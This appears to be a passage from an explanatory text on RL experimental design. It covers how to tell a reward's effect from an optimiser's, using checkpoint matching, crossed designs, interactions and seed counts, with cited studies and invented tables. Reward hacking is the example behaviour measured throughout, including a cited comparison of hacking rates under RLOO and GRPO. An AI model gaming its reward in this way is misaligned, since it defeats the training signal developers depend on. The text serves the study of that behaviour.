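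Noise can easily look like a real difference. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games. It took about 50 to 100 runs for the uncertainty in median scores to become small. Even with 100 runs on each side, comparing an algorithm with itself could produce an apparent difference of 20%.

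They recommend reporting an interval for the difference between two algorithms. This matters most when a researcher wants to claim that the optimiser makes no difference. A difference of 2 points with an interval from −1 to +5 supports that claim reasonably well, but the same difference with an interval from −15 to +19 gives almost no evidence either way.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend averaging runs with the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters. It is a sensible summary of scores but can hide rare failures. If two of ten seeds hack the reward 90% of the time and the rest never do, the interquartile mean of the hacking rate is zero. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs that exceed each score, and the same plot for hacking rates would show both failing seeds.

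The way researchers choose a checkpoint can reverse a ranking too. The published results for the CURL algorithm used its best evaluation scores, while those for DER, an older algorithm, used its scores at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER the same way as CURL, DER scored far higher. Using the best checkpoint for one optimiser and the last for another also means comparing them after different amounts of training.

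### Equal steps, equal divergence or equal reward

A researcher comparing two optimisers must first choose which point in each run to compare. Here are invented figures for two optimisers training on the same reward.

| Checkpoint | Steps | KL from reference | Proxy reward | Rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser 1 | 150 | 10 | 0.50 | 22% |
| Optimiser 1 | 300 | 20 | 0.68 | 41% |
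| Optimiser 1 | 500 | 40 | 0.80 | 60% |
| Optimiser 2 | 500 | 20 | 0.50 | 20% |

At 500 steps, the behaviour is three times as common under optimiser 1. This is the right comparison for a developer with a fixed training budget, and it includes any difference in speed.

At a divergence of 20, the rates are 41% and 20%. Matching on divergence tests whether the two optimisers move the policy in different directions when they move it equally far. Here, some of optimiser 2's divergence seems to come from changes that don't raise the reward.

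When both policies earn a reward of 0.50, the rates are 22% and 20%. Comparing policies at equal reward shows whether the optimisers earn the same score in different ways, and these two apparently don't. Optimiser 1 is mostly faster, so running optimiser 2 for longer would probably produce the same behaviour, though only a longer run can confirm this.

All three comparisons are correct, but reporting only one could suggest a large effect or almost none, depending on which is chosen. Matching on reward removes, by design, any effect that comes from learning faster, so it can't measure the optimiser's total effect. It also works only within a single reward function, since a score of 0.50 under one reward needn't mean the same as 0.50 under another.

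Training runs that are equal by one measure can still differ in how much data they provide. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes one agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode and another that reaches the goal in 100. After one episode each, the first has about a hundred times as much data. Similarly, if one language model policy writes much longer responses than another, the same number of responses contains more tokens. *Empirical Design* also notes that shortening the runs on Atari dramatically changes how algorithms rank, so comparing optimisers at several run lengths is safer.

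### Cross rewards with optimisers

Changing only the optimiser shows its effect under one reward. To find out whether that effect depends on the reward, a researcher trains policies with every combination of several rewards and optimisers. With two of each and five seeds per combination, that takes 20 runs.

The table gives three invented patterns for the percentage of outputs that show a behaviour under each combination of reward (A or B) and optimiser (1 or 2). The reward effect is the average for A minus the average for B, and the optimiser effect is the average for 1 minus the average for 2. The interaction is the optimiser effect under A minus the optimiser effect under B, or $(A_1-A_2)-(B_1-B_2)$.

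| Pattern | A, 1 | A, 2 | B, 1 | B, 2 | Reward effect | Optimiser effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 60 | 58 | 20 | 22 | 38 | 0 | 4 |
| Optimiser | 60 | 20 | 58 | 22 | 0 | 38 | 4 |
| Combination | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

In the top row, the behaviour follows reward A whichever optimiser is used, so changing the reward is the obvious remedy. In the middle row, it follows optimiser 1. In the bottom row, the averages attribute 20 points each to the reward and the optimiser, which is misleading because the behaviour depends on the combination. Starting from reward B and optimiser 2, replacing either one alone changes nothing, while replacing both raises the rate to 60%.

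Measuring an interaction as precisely as an average effect takes four times as many seeds. If the rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, five seeds per combination give a standard error of about 4.5 points for each average effect and about 9 for the interaction, so the interactions of 4 points in the top two rows could easily be noise.

Whether the reward and optimiser interact can also depend on the scale. Suppose switching optimisers raises a behaviour from 10% to 20% under one reward and from 40% to 60% under another. The second increase is twice as large in percentage points, but the odds rise by a factor of 2.25 in both cases. Odds are often the more natural scale because a KL-penalised optimum multiplies them. The bottom row of the table doesn't have this ambiguity, because no change of scale can turn an effect of zero into a positive one.

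### Interactions in real experiments

Malegaonkar and colleagues tested every combination of six networks, four rewards and three exploration settings (no bonus or one of two bonuses) on the invisible-path task, with ten seeds per combination, for a total of 720 runs. The table shows the success rate of the RetNet network with and without the E3B bonus, which rewards the agent for observations that are new within the current episode.

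| Reward | No bonus | E3B bonus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 0.16 | 0.56 | +0.40 |
| Progress along the path | 0.75 | 0.61 | −0.14 |
| Goal, with a small penalty for each wrong step | 0.00 | 0.55 | +0.55 |
| Goal, with a small payment for known tiles | 0.07 | 0.55 | +0.48 |

The choice of reward makes a large difference to success without the bonus but little with it, when success stays between 0.55 and 0.61. The bonus helps under the first reward and hurts under the second, and the two effects differ by 0.54, with a standard error of about 0.03. Its average effect across those two rewards, +0.13, is therefore a poor guide to its effect under either one.

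The penalty row also shows why it is risky to reason only from the optimal policy. A perfect agent never steps off the path, so the penalty of 1/128 per wrong step doesn't change the optimal policy. Yet without a bonus, all six networks ended with a success rate of zero. The agents stayed on known safe tiles until time ran out. Either bonus got the networks with the best memory exploring again, even though one bonus added only about 0.3 times as much per step as the penalty took away.

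The result also depends on the network. With a GRU, an older kind of memory network, E3B raised success under the goal reward by only 0.04. A two-way interaction found with one model may therefore disappear with another.

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, mapped in more detail how reward weights interact with hyperparameters. They trained PPO to land a simulated spacecraft, pairing one reward weight with one hyperparameter at a time and running every combination of 100 values of each ten times. The best weight for the distance to the landing pad changed greatly with the hyperparameters, while the best weight for tilting hardly changed. How strongly a reward interacts with the optimiser can therefore depend on which part of the reward is varied.

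A crossed experiment needs an outcome measured in the same way for every policy, because scores from different rewards aren't comparable. One such experiment used landing time, which wasn't the reward. The rewards should also be on a similar scale, so that the same KL coefficient represents a similar penalty under each.

In a further experiment, Dierkes and colleagues used automatic search to tune the reward weights, the hyperparameters or both for a simulated walking robot. They did this with PPO and with SAC, an off-policy algorithm that also encourages random actions.

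| Algorithm | Default settings | Reward tuned | Hyperparameters tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |

With PPO, tuning both gained 1,237 points, more than 898, the sum of the gains from tuning each alone. With SAC, tuning both gained 2,760 points, less than the corresponding sum of 3,619. This suggests that the direction of an interaction can depend on the algorithm, but it isn't a clean test of interaction because each search chose its own settings.

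Rewards and algorithms can be crossed on a smaller scale. To compare reward functions for a user study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) trained 18 agents using Q-learning, Sarsa and its variant Expected Sarsa, with a grid of learning rates and exploration rates. Yao and colleagues varied the reward under GRPO and the algorithm under the refusal-phrase reward, but never crossed the two, so their results can't show whether RLOO would still hack more than GRPO under a better reward.

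### Is "reward or optimiser" a false choice?

One objection to all of these tests is that the question makes no sense, because every trained behaviour needs both a reward and an optimiser, just as the area of a rectangle needs both a length and a width. Yao and colleagues similarly say that the reward creates an opportunity for hacking and the algorithm determines how efficiently training finds and reinforces it.

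The objection is right about percentages of blame. In the combination pattern, the behaviour appears 60% of the time with reward A and optimiser 1, and 20% of the time with any other combination. Replacing either the reward or the optimiser therefore lowers the rate by 40 points. The two effects add up to 80 points, but there are only 40 points to explain, so the data don't determine how much of the difference is due to the reward and how much to the optimiser.

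Both effects are still well defined. For example, a researcher can find the effect of replacing reward A with reward B by training with each and keeping everything else the same. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* uses the phrase "nature versus nurture" for the differences between agents that come from their initial weights and those that come from their data. RL researchers can rerun training with one factor changed, which biologists can rarely do with an organism's life.

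The measured effect of the reward depends on which rewards are compared, so one comparison doesn't establish it in general. For example, replacing an exact-match reward with one that deducts points for each search will probably change how often the policy searches, but replacing it with a slightly more lenient match may not.

Shares of variance have the same limitation. *Learning to Design RNA* (2018) estimated how much of the variation in an RL system's performance each setting explained. The four most important settings included an exponent in the reward, PPO's learning rate, its entropy bonus and the size of a network layer. If the search had covered a wider range of learning rates and a narrower range of exponents, the learning rate would probably have seemed more important and the reward less important.

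The boundary between reward and optimiser is also partly a convention. Malegaonkar and colleagues add their exploration bonus to the reward before calculating advantages, so it could count as part of the reward or the optimiser. With the bonus, RetNet's success rises from 0.16 to 0.56 however the bonus is classified. A causal claim needs a precise account of what the researcher changed and what stayed the same, but it doesn't depend on that classification.
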